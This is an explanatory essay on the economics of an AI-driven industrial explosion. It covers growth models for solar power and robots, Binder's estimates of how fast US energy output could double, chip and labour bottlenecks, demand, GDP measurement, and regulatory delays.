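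Solar power differs from oil in this model because companies manufacture panels but have to find oil. If making panels always requires human labour, output per person can't keep growing without new technology. If each panel also yields too little energy, and energy is essential for making more panels, output per person shrinks, which is Lemoine's version of the net energy cliff.

Growth can continue if energy can replace the other inputs in making panels. In terms of payback time, Lemoine's result is then

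growth of energy per person = 1/T − λ − ρ

where T is the payback time, λ is the share of panels that wears out each year, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. With a payback time of 1.6 years, and λ and ρ both at 3%, energy per person would grow by about 0.57 a year.

Robots can have the same effect. In Lemoine's last version of the model, robots and energy make both solar panels and more robots. If panels multiplied faster than robots, there would be too few robots to make the next panels, and if robots multiplied faster, there would be too little energy to run them. Both therefore end up growing at the same rate.

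Energy per person then grows indefinitely if panels and robots, used only to build more panels and robots, would multiply at a faster rate than people discount the future. This condition is easier to meet when each panel yields more energy, robots are easier to make, and both last longer. Binder's solar economy would easily meet it, since it could grow at a rate of 0.48 a year and people discount the future at a rate of perhaps 0.03–0.10 a year.

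Lemoine defines EROI differently in his model. He adds the energy invested at a given moment to the resulting growth in the energy supply, then divides the sum by the energy invested. If population grows by 1% a year, this ratio has to stay above 1.01 to keep energy per person from falling. That threshold can't be compared with the EROI of 5 or 20 in engineering studies, which add up energy over a system's whole life.

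EROI, even as he defines it, is a poor guide to how well an economy is doing. In one simulation it falls to about 1.05 while energy becomes abundant, because the economy keeps investing so much of its energy in growth. In another, an oil economy shrinks even though its EROI stays above the threshold.

Lemoine shows that solar power and robots could sustain growth without new inventions, but the growth he describes need not be explosive. People still help to produce the final goods, so output grows more slowly than energy:

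growth of output per person = growth of energy per person × e ÷ (e + l)

where e and l measure how strongly output responds to energy and labour. If e were 0.1 and l were 0.6, output per person would grow only one-seventh as fast as energy. Energy growth of 0.48 a year would then raise output per person by about 7% a year. As robots took over the remaining work, l would fall towards zero and output would grow almost as fast as energy.

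## How long would the change from today's economy take?

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that if human-level AI could run factories tomorrow, the United States could double its energy output in about four to five years, and double it again in about half that time. The doubling time of about a year applies only later, once the economy has shifted towards industries that build productive capacity.

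### Why the first doubling is slow

Today's economy makes too little of what new factories need. With total output unchanged, the machinery industry would have to double four times to reach its 17% share in the fastest-growing economy. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, electronics and fabricated metal products, such as tanks and steel beams, would each have to grow to about six times their present share.

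Small industries can catch up quickly, because a modest amount of steel and labour can enlarge them several times. In Binder's model, machinery and primary metals double within months. Energy takes years, because it is already a large industry and each new power station needs a lot of capital. Everything else needs energy, so Binder uses the output of utilities, which supply electricity, gas and water, as the best single measure of the economy's size.

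Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors would outbid each other for machinery and construction workers. Idle factories would start up again, and more people might work in factories than before.

### Growing from a small seed

A simple model shows how the starting point affects the timing. Suppose investors put a share s of GDP each year into a new sector where robots do all the work. The sector starts with nothing and reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows at the maximum rate g, plus whatever investors add:

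dK/dt = gK + sY

Y is the GDP of the existing economy, which the model holds constant. The solution is K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1). If it takes v dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, the new sector produces K/v. Total output has doubled once K/v equals Y, which happens after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gv/s) years

If g is 0.6 a year, v is 3 (roughly the present American ratio) and investors divert 13% of GDP, output doubles after 4.5 years (gv/s = 13.8). If they divert only 0.1%, it doubles after 12.5 years (gv/s = 1,800). Binder gives about five and about twelve years for these cases. The table shows the years to the first doubling for other values.

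| Share of GDP invested | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 5.7 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

Cutting investment to a tenth adds only about four years when g is 0.6, because the new sector soon pays for most of its own growth. A few investors could therefore start an industrial explosion without most of the economy taking part, though it would take longer.

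Later doublings are faster. With 13% of GDP invested and a g of 0.6, the second doubling takes 1.8 years and the third takes 1.4.

The 13% is an upper bound. Americans invest about 18% of GDP, including about 13% of GDP in physical things such as buildings, equipment and housing. To divert that entire 13%, they would have to stop building homes and replacing worn-out machines, so the existing economy would shrink instead of staying constant. The model also assumes that investors can turn money into whatever equipment they want, but the machinery industry produces too little for them to spend 13% of GDP mostly on machinery.

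### Following 71 industries

Binder's main model removes that assumption by dividing the American economy into 71 industries. A computer program acts as a central planner, choosing at each moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much to add. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows, and the economy can't use more of any product than it has. Consumption and net exports stay as they are today.

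The planner's choice of final product hardly matters. According to the turnpike theorem, the best way to make a very large number of shoes in the distant future is to move first to the fastest-growing mix of industries, then switch to shoes near the end. Similarly, a driver on a long trip goes out of the way to reach a motorway.

The next table shows how many years the planner needs to multiply energy output if new plants start work immediately.

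| Energy output compared with today | Free labour, present operating hours | Paying for robots and computing, present hours | Paying for both, running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Paying for robots and computing delays the first doubling by only about two months. Running plants day and night brings it forward by nearly two years. With plants running day and night, the second doubling takes 1.4 years and the third takes 1.1, which is close to the economy's eventual steady rate.

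The number of robots grows from almost none to 20 million around the fourth year, and to hundreds of millions by the eighth if plants run day and night. At $30,000 each, the first 20 million would cost $600 billion, about 2% of American GDP. Working around the clock, they could do the work of about 80 million people, or half the American workforce.

Binder notes that Denain and Rivière's study of humanoid production gives broadly similar numbers. But their estimate covers the whole world, while his robots all work in the United States, so the two agree only loosely. To match Binder's numbers, American companies would have to buy most of the world's humanoids, or use many fixed arms and wheeled machines instead.

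Dismantling existing buildings and equipment for parts would save little time. When Binder lets the planner do this, energy output doubles at most a few months earlier. Most existing capital makes things people still need, and much of the rest is housing, which is little use for building factories. Forethought is more optimistic about reusing existing capital, but its argument is about making the first robots, which a car plant could help with even though it couldn't replace a power station.

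### Waiting for plants and paying for consumption

The 2.4-year figure also requires consumption to stay frozen, which would mean investing more than 60% of output by the second year and almost 90% by the fourth. Binder doesn't expect any real economy to do this. Even at the height of the Second World War, the United States spent only about 40% of its output on the war.

He therefore limits investment to a fixed share of output and adds a delay before new plants start working. People never consume less than they do today, and all plants run day and night.

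| Largest share of output invested | Average delay | Years until energy output doubles | Years until it quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 30% | None | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 | More than 10 |

Investing more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up the change, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Investing less slows it down. If people consumed 80% of output, about as much as Americans do now, the first doubling would take just under six years even without delays.

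Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range. With half of output invested and a half-year delay, energy output would grow by about 17% a year during the first doubling, nearly six times as fast as the world economy grows now. During the second doubling it would grow by about 35% a year, slightly above the threshold for transformative growth, which is ten times the current rate. With 30% invested and a one-year delay, growth would still be below that threshold ten years after the start. Human-level AI could therefore exist for several years while growth was very fast but not yet transformative.

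### How long construction takes

Binder's range depends on an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years. He assumes a delay of half a year for buildings, which corresponds to about a year of construction, and about a month for equipment, as in his calculation of the maximum growth rate. The table's one-year average would fit buildings that took three years to finish and equipment that took six months to start working.

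A determined company can build quickly. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days and delivered the first cars from it at the end of 2019, less than a year after breaking ground. xAI set up its first large data centre, in Memphis, even faster, in about four months of 2024. But it used an existing factory building, and it brought in gas turbines because the grid couldn't yet supply enough power.

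Electrical equipment has been much slower. In 2025, buyers typically waited more than two years for large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that power lines can carry it. Manufacturers could expand, but they would need new factories, special steel, and people or robots able to wind the coils. Binder applies the same delay to every industry, so power is probably too easy to expand in his model. This matters because energy is already the slowest part of the transition.

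The model also keeps today's mix of energy sources. An economy that built only solar farms and batteries would have a lower maximum growth rate, about 0.45 a year by Binder's estimate. With that rate and 13% of GDP invested, the seed formula gives a first doubling after 5.4 years instead of 4.5.

American industry in the Second World War is the best example of an entire economy changing what it makes. Factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944. Output rose sixteenfold in four years, and the later aircraft were much heavier on average. Carmakers stopped building civilian cars in 1942 and made engines, tanks and bombers.

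Over the same four years, the American economy grew by about three-quarters, and electricity generation by a little over half. At that pace, electricity generation would take more than six years to double. This pattern matches Binder's model, in which small industries grow many times over while energy grows more slowly. His four to five years would be faster than the wartime pace, but the wartime economy was short of workers and was directed at producing weapons rather than as much power as possible. Neither limit would apply to an automated economy once it had enough robots.

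### Automation that works from the first day

Binder's model assumes that reliable robots, designs for automated factories and construction methods suited to machines all exist on the first day, and that investors start using them at once. He accepts that in reality investors might hesitate and the first automated building projects would probably be slower than later ones, both of which would add time to his estimate.

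The assumption about operating hours is also hard to meet in the first year, because there would be too few robots to staff the night shifts. People could fill some of those shifts for high enough pay, as they did during the war. Otherwise the early years would look more like the slower columns of Binder's model, in which energy takes over four years to double even without construction delays.

His planner also knows exactly what every industry will need for years ahead. Real companies decide whether to build a power station based on the demand they expect, and they may expect too little or too much. If machine-tool makers doubted the boom would last, they would expand less than the planner would. AI could improve forecasts and coordination, but it couldn't guarantee that competing owners followed one plan.

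Other simplifications make the estimated change too slow. Binder starts from the 2017 economy, but the economy will probably be more automated and make more capital goods by the time human-level AI arrives. He also requires all new production to come from American plants, so the country can't buy extra machine tools from Japan or Germany. A country that already makes a lot of steel and machinery, such as China, would have less to change. Binder leaves these effects out because they are at least as uncertain as the construction delays.

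### AI directing human workers

The expansion could begin before there were enough robots, with AI directing human workers. This is the first of three stages that Forethought describes. As in Shulman's scenario, an AI would guide workers through their phones or other sensors. It could also reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects by tracking everyone's work. This stage needs no new hardware, so it could start soon after human-level AI. In Forethought's summary of the research note, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that this stage could raise physical output tenfold "within a few years".

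The tenfold figure combines a doubling of each worker's output, a tripling from better-run companies and a doubling of the manual workforce. For individual workers, Davidson and Hadshar rely on studies of mostly manual jobs, which suggest that roughly the top one in a thousand workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average. For companies, they cite three papers suggesting that raising a firm's productivity by two standard deviations, from average to about the top 2%, would multiply its output by 1.7 to 3.7.

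Doubling each worker's output is optimistic but possible. An AI that gave good instructions all day might bring most people close to the level of an excellent colleague, although it couldn't give them the same strength or manual skill. The gain for companies is harder to believe. Some firms are more productive partly because they employ better workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the improvement twice. Binder's figures on management imply that AI could raise a typical factory's output by only 10% to 15% with the same inputs.

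In the textbook formula, twice as many workers who are each twice as productive would raise output by a factor of 2.5. The increase is less than fourfold because the larger workforce would share the same machines. Combined with a threefold gain from better companies, this would make output 7.6 times as large, or about 2.9 times as large with Binder's smaller gain.

Even the lower figure may be too high for the first few years, because three times as many goods would need about three times as much metal and energy. Binder's maximum growth rate with free labour rises by 39% when plants run day and night instead of their present hours. As a rough estimate, this suggests that existing plants could produce at most about 40% more on average. Tenfold output would require far more equipment, which takes years to build.

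Some industries have much more room to expand. American building sites operate about 40 hours a week, so two or three shifts of people following an AI's instructions could get far more out of the same cranes and excavators. In a fast-growing economy, construction's share of output would need to be about four times what it is now. AI-directed workers could therefore help most with construction, the part of the transition for which there would otherwise be too few robots.

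### Could chips delay everything?

Chips are the most disputed bottleneck. Every robot needs computing power, and so does every AI that replaces an office worker. The chip industry depends on a few companies and takes years to build a plant.

The number of chips a robot needs is very uncertain. Binder's calculation uses Carlsmith's central estimate of the human brain's computing power. By that estimate, one AI chip could control nearly four robots, and each robot would need about $14,000 of data centre. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, may be comparable to one brain, in which case each robot would need its own chip.

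The 20 million robots of the fourth year would need about 5 million chips on Carlsmith's central estimate and 20 million on Shulman's. Chip companies already sell several million AI chips a year, so either number looks achievable. But if AI needed a hundred times as much computing as Carlsmith's central estimate, a figure near the top of his plausible range, the robots would need more than 500 million chips. The data centre capacity for each robot would cost about $1.4 million, more than the value of five years of its work at $30 an hour. Few companies would buy such robots until computing became much cheaper.

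Robots would also need chips that could otherwise run AI for office work. On Carlsmith's central estimate, replacing every American worker would take about 10 million chips, and replacing all the world's 3.5 billion workers would take more than 200 million. A chip that can do the work of a $100-an-hour engineer is worth more in an office than in a robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker. Chip supply would have to grow a lot, since by Shulman's comparison, 10 million H100s a year would add the equivalent of 10 million brains to a world with 8 billion.

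The supply of chips grows slowly because chip plants take years to build. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there at the end of 2024. Companies build faster in Taiwan, but a new plant there still usually takes about two years.

A long construction time doesn't by itself prevent rapid growth. If each chip plant took three years to build and the industry wanted to double every year, it would need to have seven times its present capacity under construction at all times. That might be affordable, because chips are a small share of the capital in Binder's automated economy. He argues that spending more on such a small industry could make up for its long delays.

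That argument is stronger for steady growth than for the first few years. However much investors spent, new plants would take two or three years to open. Until then, robot makers would depend on existing plants, plants already under construction, and chips that would otherwise go into phones, games and cars.

Spending more money also can't quickly replace scarce suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It ships about 50 a year and has delivered roughly 300 in total. To double that stock within one year, it would have to make six times as many as it does now. Each machine contains more than 100,000 parts, some of which only one company can make.

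Binder's transition model can't show this kind of shortage because one of its 71 industries includes chips, computers, phones and measuring instruments, as if a factory for one could make any of the others. His calculation of the maximum growth rate separates chips from these products but still treats all chips as alike.

Chipmakers could get round the shortage by using older lithography machines, which are much more common and made by several companies. These machines can produce chips that do the same calculations but use more silicon and electricity. Such chips would be a poor choice for the largest data centres but good enough for many robots, which could draw power from the factory. Using them would raise the cost of computing, perhaps several times over. Binder finds that even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy could double every 18 months once the transition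 was complete.

If AI needs about as much computing as a brain, a shortage of chips would probably delay the first doubling by a year or two at most. If it needs a hundred times as much, the shortage could delay the whole transition until AI became more efficient or the chip industry had grown many times larger.

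## Would work that cannot be automated, or too little demand, keep growth slow?

Work that only people can do would eventually limit an automated economy, but probably not before output had grown many times over. If machines could do all but 5% of today's work, output could still rise at least 20-fold, provided that workers could move into the remaining jobs. Demand is unlikely to run out early, because most people are poor and rival states want more power. But measured GDP could grow slowly even while physical production multiplied.

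### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

A weak link is a task that is essential to production and cannot be automated, so it limits total output. In the podcast interview that McDowell wrote up, Chad Jones compares production to a chain of 20 links. If 17 of them become infinitely strong, the chain is still only as strong as the weakest of the other three.

Baumol's cost disease is the effect of weak links on prices. Suppose factory workers become ten times as productive while a nursery teacher looks after as many children as before. Nurseries have to raise wages to keep teachers from leaving for better-paid jobs, so childcare becomes expensive compared with manufactured goods. As households spend more of their income on childcare, overall growth depends increasingly on the work where productivity rises least.

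The economist Samuel Hammond gives another example in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). A Starbucks barista in Washington earns about $17 an hour, while the average wage in India is $2 to $3. Machines can already pour coffee, but people in a rich city will pay for a person to do it.

### If 5% of the work stays human

Imagine 20 workers who each do one of 20 tasks, and a product that needs equal amounts of all 20. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks. If the 19 freed workers stay idle, output doesn't rise, because the last worker is no faster than before. If they all learn the last task, output can rise 20-fold, as long as the machines also do 20 times as much of the other 19 tasks.

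In this example, extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage of another. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well one task can substitute for another. When σ is zero, extra work on one task can't make up for any of the shortage. When σ is between zero and one, extra work helps, but every task remains essential. When σ is one or more, enough work on one task can make up for almost any shortage of another.

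Suppose people keep a share h of the work, and machines can do unlimited amounts of the rest. For σ below one, output is multiplied by

m × (1/h)^(σ/(1 − σ))

where m is how many times as many people as before do the remaining work. If all freed workers move into it, m equals 1/h and the formula becomes (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ)). The table shows the result when people keep 5% of the work.

| Elasticity of substitution | No freed workers move | Half move | All move |
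|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10.5 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 38 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 210 | 400 |

The last column assumes that freed workers can do the remaining jobs immediately, and as well as the people who already do them. That is plausible if the remaining work is looking after people, but much less so if it is surgery or negotiating mergers. High wages in the remaining jobs would give people a strong reason to retrain, so difficult training would only delay much of the gain, though a shortage of rare talent could prevent it.

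The larger figures also depend on machines doing unlimited work. If machines did only a hundred times as much of each automated task, the gain at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 83-fold rather than 400-fold.

The result also depends on what the 5% is a share of. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 81% of the tasks in American business by 2023. If people kept 5% of all tasks, they would keep about a quarter of the work they do now. With an elasticity of 0.3, output would then rise about 8.5-fold even if all the freed workers moved to the remaining tasks.

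The same reasoning applies to AI without capable robots. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited automation of all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise output by only 18%. But their calculation leaves the former office workers idle. If those workers took manual jobs and doubled the manual workforce, and the amount of machinery also doubled, output would be 2.4 times its level before automation.

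These are all one-time gains, so their speed matters as much as their size. A 20-fold gain means growth of about 35% a year if it takes ten years, which is transformative, but only 3% a year if it takes a century. *Explosive growth from AI automation* makes this point against the Baumol argument, which can show that growth will eventually slow but doesn't rule out very fast growth first.

### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

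In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms give each task to a machine or a worker, whichever is cheaper. New ideas improve machines faster than they improve people, so machines gradually take over more tasks. The extra output pays for more research, which produces more ideas.

They set the elasticity at 0.3, partly because of a review of many studies of how easily machines replace labour. They also note that the share of American business income going to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power kept growing enormously. One would expect this if computing can't replace the other things production needs.

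Shulman instead attributes the weak return on computing power to the small share of the economy's tasks that computers have done so far. If he is right, the share of income going to computers should rise as AI takes on more kinds of work. If that income share keeps falling, it would support Jones and Tonetti's view.

To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and have since taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. They conclude that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers improved at theirs. Without further automation after 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened.

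These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If tasks were really automated at half the rate it reported, the 3.6 points would fall to 0.1. In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results.

They then simulate two futures. If machines keep improving as they have in American business generally, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than they would have been if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches nearly 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people still do some essential work. No real economy could have infinite income, so the model must stop applying before then.

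The figures are still changing. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (slides from May 2026) reports growth reaching 13% in the faster case. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates that 13% to 2040 and instead predicts growth of at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

In the slower future, whether people keep a few tasks forever hardly matters for the next 75 years. The pace of automation matters far more. In the model, automating a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year adds about x/(1 − σ) to annual growth. The historical rate of 1.7% adds about 2.4 percentage points, and the computer industry's rate of about 4% adds nearly 6. Growth of 30% a year would require automating about 21% of the remaining human tasks every year, or half of them roughly every three years.

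That is five times faster than even the computer industry has managed. But human-level AI with capable robots could, by definition, do nearly all the remaining tasks, and firms would then be limited mainly by how fast they could build and install the machines. Jones and Tonetti's equations produce explosive growth once machines can do everything, so their forecast is mostly a prediction that such AI will come late or spread slowly.

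*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. The simulations suggest the date of full automation explains at least as much of it. Jones said in the interview McDowell wrote up that he saw no reason why growth couldn't become much faster within 25 years.

### Which work would stay human?

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people will probably keep doing for at least several decades. These include comforting a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Most of this work is not needed to make steel, robots or solar panels. A shortage of kindergarten teachers would make childcare expensive, but it wouldn't stop robots from building more robot factories.

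Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe an economy of this kind. Machines can make more machines without people, but consumer goods and services still need human labour. In one version, consumption is proportional to

K^α × L^(1 − α)

where K is the stock of machines, L is human labour and α measures how much machines contribute. Consumption then grows at α times the rate at which machines multiply. If α is one-third and the number of machines doubles every year, consumption doubles every three years. If machines can't replace labour even that well, consumption eventually grows only as fast as people become more productive, however many machines there are.

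Weak links would slow an industrial explosion directly only if they were part of the loop in which machines make more machines. Candidates include awkward repairs, wiring that robots can't yet handle, and inspections that the law reserves for people. Korinek expects people to remain the final judges of whether AI acts on the right values, which might require human overseers in every factory.

Industry employs about a quarter of the world's workers. Suppose its workforce doubled and people still had to do 5% of industrial work. Even with no substitution between tasks, industrial output could rise 40-fold, or a little over five doublings. At one doubling a year, human labour would seriously limit further growth after about five years unless engineers automated more of the remaining work, but output would already have been transformed by then.

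Shulman's reply to sceptical economists was that they had implicitly assumed a weaker AI. That reply applies to part of Jones and Tonetti's list. If robots can't rewire an old building, then AI and robots together don't yet match a human electrician. But the reply doesn't apply to jobs that customers want a human to do. A robot might play better tennis than any human, but people might still pay to watch humans.

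Jones notes that land and natural resources could also become weak links. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5%. In a model where that share stays fixed at 5%, full automation raises the share going to capital from 33% to 95%. Each percentage point of technological progress then supports growth of 20% a year instead of 1.5%. But the resource share stays fixed only if the elasticity of substitution between resources and everything else is one. If the elasticity were lower, scarce resources would take a growing share of income and eventually stop growth.

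### Models that predict explosive growth

Trammell and Korinek's review finds that growth accelerates dramatically in almost any standard model once machines can replace labour well enough. In the simplest case, output equals AK + BL, where K is the number of machines, A is the number of machines each one can build in a year, L is human labour and B is its productivity. Even if A never rises, the machine part of the economy grows exponentially. If A rises, growth keeps speeding up and workers' share of income falls towards zero. The models give similar results partly because they all assume that machines can do the workers' jobs, so the results don't show that machines will be able to do them.

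Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who wrote *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put a price on that assumption. In their model, which has no technical progress, growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save. They estimate that enough computing to match a brain costs about $15,000, so people would have to save about 20% of output.

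That price doesn't include a robot. If a $30,000 robot working around the clock replaces four people, replacing each person costs another $7,500, and the required savings rate rises to about 27%, close to what the world saves now. The formula also leaves out wear, which matters for chips and robots that last only a few years, so the true required rate is higher.

Erdil and Besiroglu also examine nine counterarguments:

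- regulation
- scarce inputs that an economy can't multiply
- slow progress in automation
- difficulty making AI do what people intend
- research that proves harder than expected
- gains that don't show up in productivity statistics
- a preference for goods made by people
- the failure of earlier technologies to speed up growth
- physical limits

Erdil and Besiroglu judge most of these objections unlikely to be decisive, though regulation could be. They argue that many of the objections are made without quantifying how much growth would still be possible. Even so, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. In 2025 they co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they now have a commercial interest in the subject.

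Korinek has since worked on a model in which much less automation is enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy where output pays for chips and research, and better technology raises output again. In this model, automating 13% of tasks in every sector is enough to make growth speed up without limit, and automating 8% doubles the steady growth rate.

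The 13% threshold depends on an elasticity of one, which rules out weak links. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues acknowledge this in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* and say that such bottlenecks are important. They add that fast enough automation can still overcome the bottlenecks, which is consistent with the 21% a year calculated from Jones and Tonetti's model. Near the threshold, growth could also take many decades to become very fast.

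The model is more informative about where automation matters most. In it, automating a task in computer hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because hardware research has so far met much weaker diminishing returns than other research. The model therefore mostly supports the stronger claim, in which AI speeds up invention, and is weaker evidence about an economy that only copies its existing factories.

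### Hammond's objection to the models

Hammond argues that these models predict explosive growth almost automatically, because they assume that an economy can keep accumulating everything it needs. Their predictions also depend on a "knife-edge", because growth eventually fades if doubling all the machines slightly less than doubles output, but rises towards infinity if it more than doubles output.

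This is a good objection to predictions of endless growth, but not to predictions of ten doublings. Suppose output rises with the 0.9 power of the number of machines, so that doubling the machines raises output by 87%. If people reinvest a fixed share of output, the percentage growth rate of the machine stock halves only after the stock has grown about a thousandfold, which is ten doublings. Growth would fade, but only after the economy had changed completely.

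He also cites Qatar, where migrants are so plentiful that one more worker adds very little. Extra workers add little when their number rises and everything else stays the same, but in an industrial explosion the machines and power plants would multiply along with the robots that run them.

Hammond forecasts that AI will cause a large but temporary increase in growth. He cites research suggesting that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. This weakens the case that invention will accelerate, but Binder's calculation assumes no rise in productivity.

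### Who would buy the output?

Hammond's strongest point is about demand. He argues that if owners spent all their income on building more capital, production would grow faster than consumption and profits would collapse, leaving something like China's empty "ghost cities". Consumption also has limits, since a collector who owns hundreds of cars still has only 24 hours a day to drive them.

People are still far from those limits. The world produces about $25,000 of goods and services per person a year, adjusted for price differences. Giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American who consumes $250,000 a year would take ten times today's output, or more than three doublings, even if none of that output were invested.

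Poor people can buy an automated economy's output only if they have money. Every dollar of output is income for someone, so the world as a whole could afford what it made. Workers now receive about two-thirds of that income, but in such an economy most of it would go to the owners of machines. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise because plentiful machines make human work more valuable, or fall because investors move capital from the equipment people use into robots. If wages fell and governments redistributed little, the economy would make what owners and governments wanted.

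Owners tend to save more than workers, which would raise investment. Whether they would keep saving as much depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, which is measured by θ in Binder's Ramsey model. With a maximum growth rate of 0.59 a year and a discount rate of 0.10, growth stays above 30% a year only if θ is below about 1.6. With a maximum rate of 0.95, θ can be as high as 2.8. Estimates of θ range from about 1 to 2, so weak demand could keep growth from being transformative in the slower case. Even if θ were 5, the slower economy would still grow by about 10% a year, three times as fast as today's.

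Falling prices could discourage investors too. A machine that builds a copy of itself in a year is a poor investment if the price of machines halves over the same year, because its owner ends up with two machines that are together worth only what the first one was. Private investment would therefore continue only while people wanted what the machines could eventually make.

A government that feared its rivals would want more steel, drones and power stations even if its citizens had all the cars they could use. Binder's example of two competing countries shows that a state that reinvests less can fall far behind within a couple of years. Rivalry could therefore keep physical output growing after consumers had all they wanted, unless the rivals agreed to stop expanding.

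### Physical output and GDP

Physical output can multiply while GDP barely grows, because GDP weights each product by its price. Suppose people initially spend 20% of their income on manufactured goods and 80% on services that only people can provide. Output of goods doubles every year, output of services stays the same, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. The table compares two ways of measuring GDP, both starting at 1.

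| Year | Quantity of goods | GDP with prices updated continually | GDP at the starting prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.21 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 1.24 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.25 | 206 |

After ten years, the economy makes a thousand times as many goods. Measured at the starting prices, GDP has risen about 200-fold. If statisticians keep updating prices, it has risen by only 25%, because goods become so cheap that people spend almost nothing on them. The United States and many other countries update prices every year, so their statistics would look more like the slower column.

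The example leaves out investment, which also counts towards GDP. If half of all spending went on new machines, and the number of new machines grew by 50% a year, that alone would add about 25 percentage points to GDP growth. Measured GDP would therefore grow quickly during an industrial explosion as long as people spent much of their income on new machines. It would grow much more slowly than industry if machines became so cheap that even enormous numbers cost little.

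Growth in physical output is a better test of transformative change than GDP growth. The climate, the demand for ore and the military balance depend on how many power stations, mines and weapons exist, not on their share of spending. GDP is a better guide to how much people value what they get. Hammond gives the example of a planet made of diamond, which adds nothing to GDP if nobody values it.

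## Could people prevent or delay it?

People could probably delay an industrial explosion by several years, and perhaps by more than a decade, but preventing one for good would be much harder. Businesses might adopt the machines slowly, or some countries might restrict them while others went ahead. To prevent an explosion permanently, all the countries able to build an automated economy would have to agree not to, and keep to that agreement for as long as the technology existed.

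### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI will change the economy over decades, because people, companies and institutions adapt slowly even when a technology works. They point out that factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. If automated industry spread that slowly, economic growth could stay ordinary for a generation after human-level AI arrives.

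But new factories have no old layout to redesign, and AI that could do an engineer's work could plan them. Binder expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains. He notes that people have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* says the roadblocks people expected "don't seem to exist in practice so far". This evidence is mostly about software, which runs on computers people already own, so it is weaker evidence about robots, which somebody has to build and install.

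Slow adoption by most companies would not by itself keep growth slow, because a small automated sector could pay for its own expansion. In the simple model of such a sector, a $30 trillion economy would take 20 years to double its output only if investors put no more than about $330 million a year into it. The model is unrealistic for such small sums, since even one chip plant costs far more. Still, it shows that growth would stay slow only if something limited how fast the automated companies themselves could expand.

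Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error, because nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair when predicting when rapid growth will begin, but a few years would matter much more to a government that needed them to write laws or negotiate with its rivals.

### Land, permits and nuclear power

The economist Eli Dourado argued in 2023 that better AI would do little for growth unless politics changed too. He pointed to housing, energy, transport and health, four large industries that computers and the internet had not transformed. Housing is scarce mainly because of land-use rules, and permitting delays energy projects. The cost of clinical trials has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly, he says, because of how the industry works. Even if an AI designed a better drug or power line, people would still have to wait for the trial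 or permit before using it.

Permits for land and energy could slow an industrial explosion more than the other obstacles, because every mine, factory and power station needs a site.

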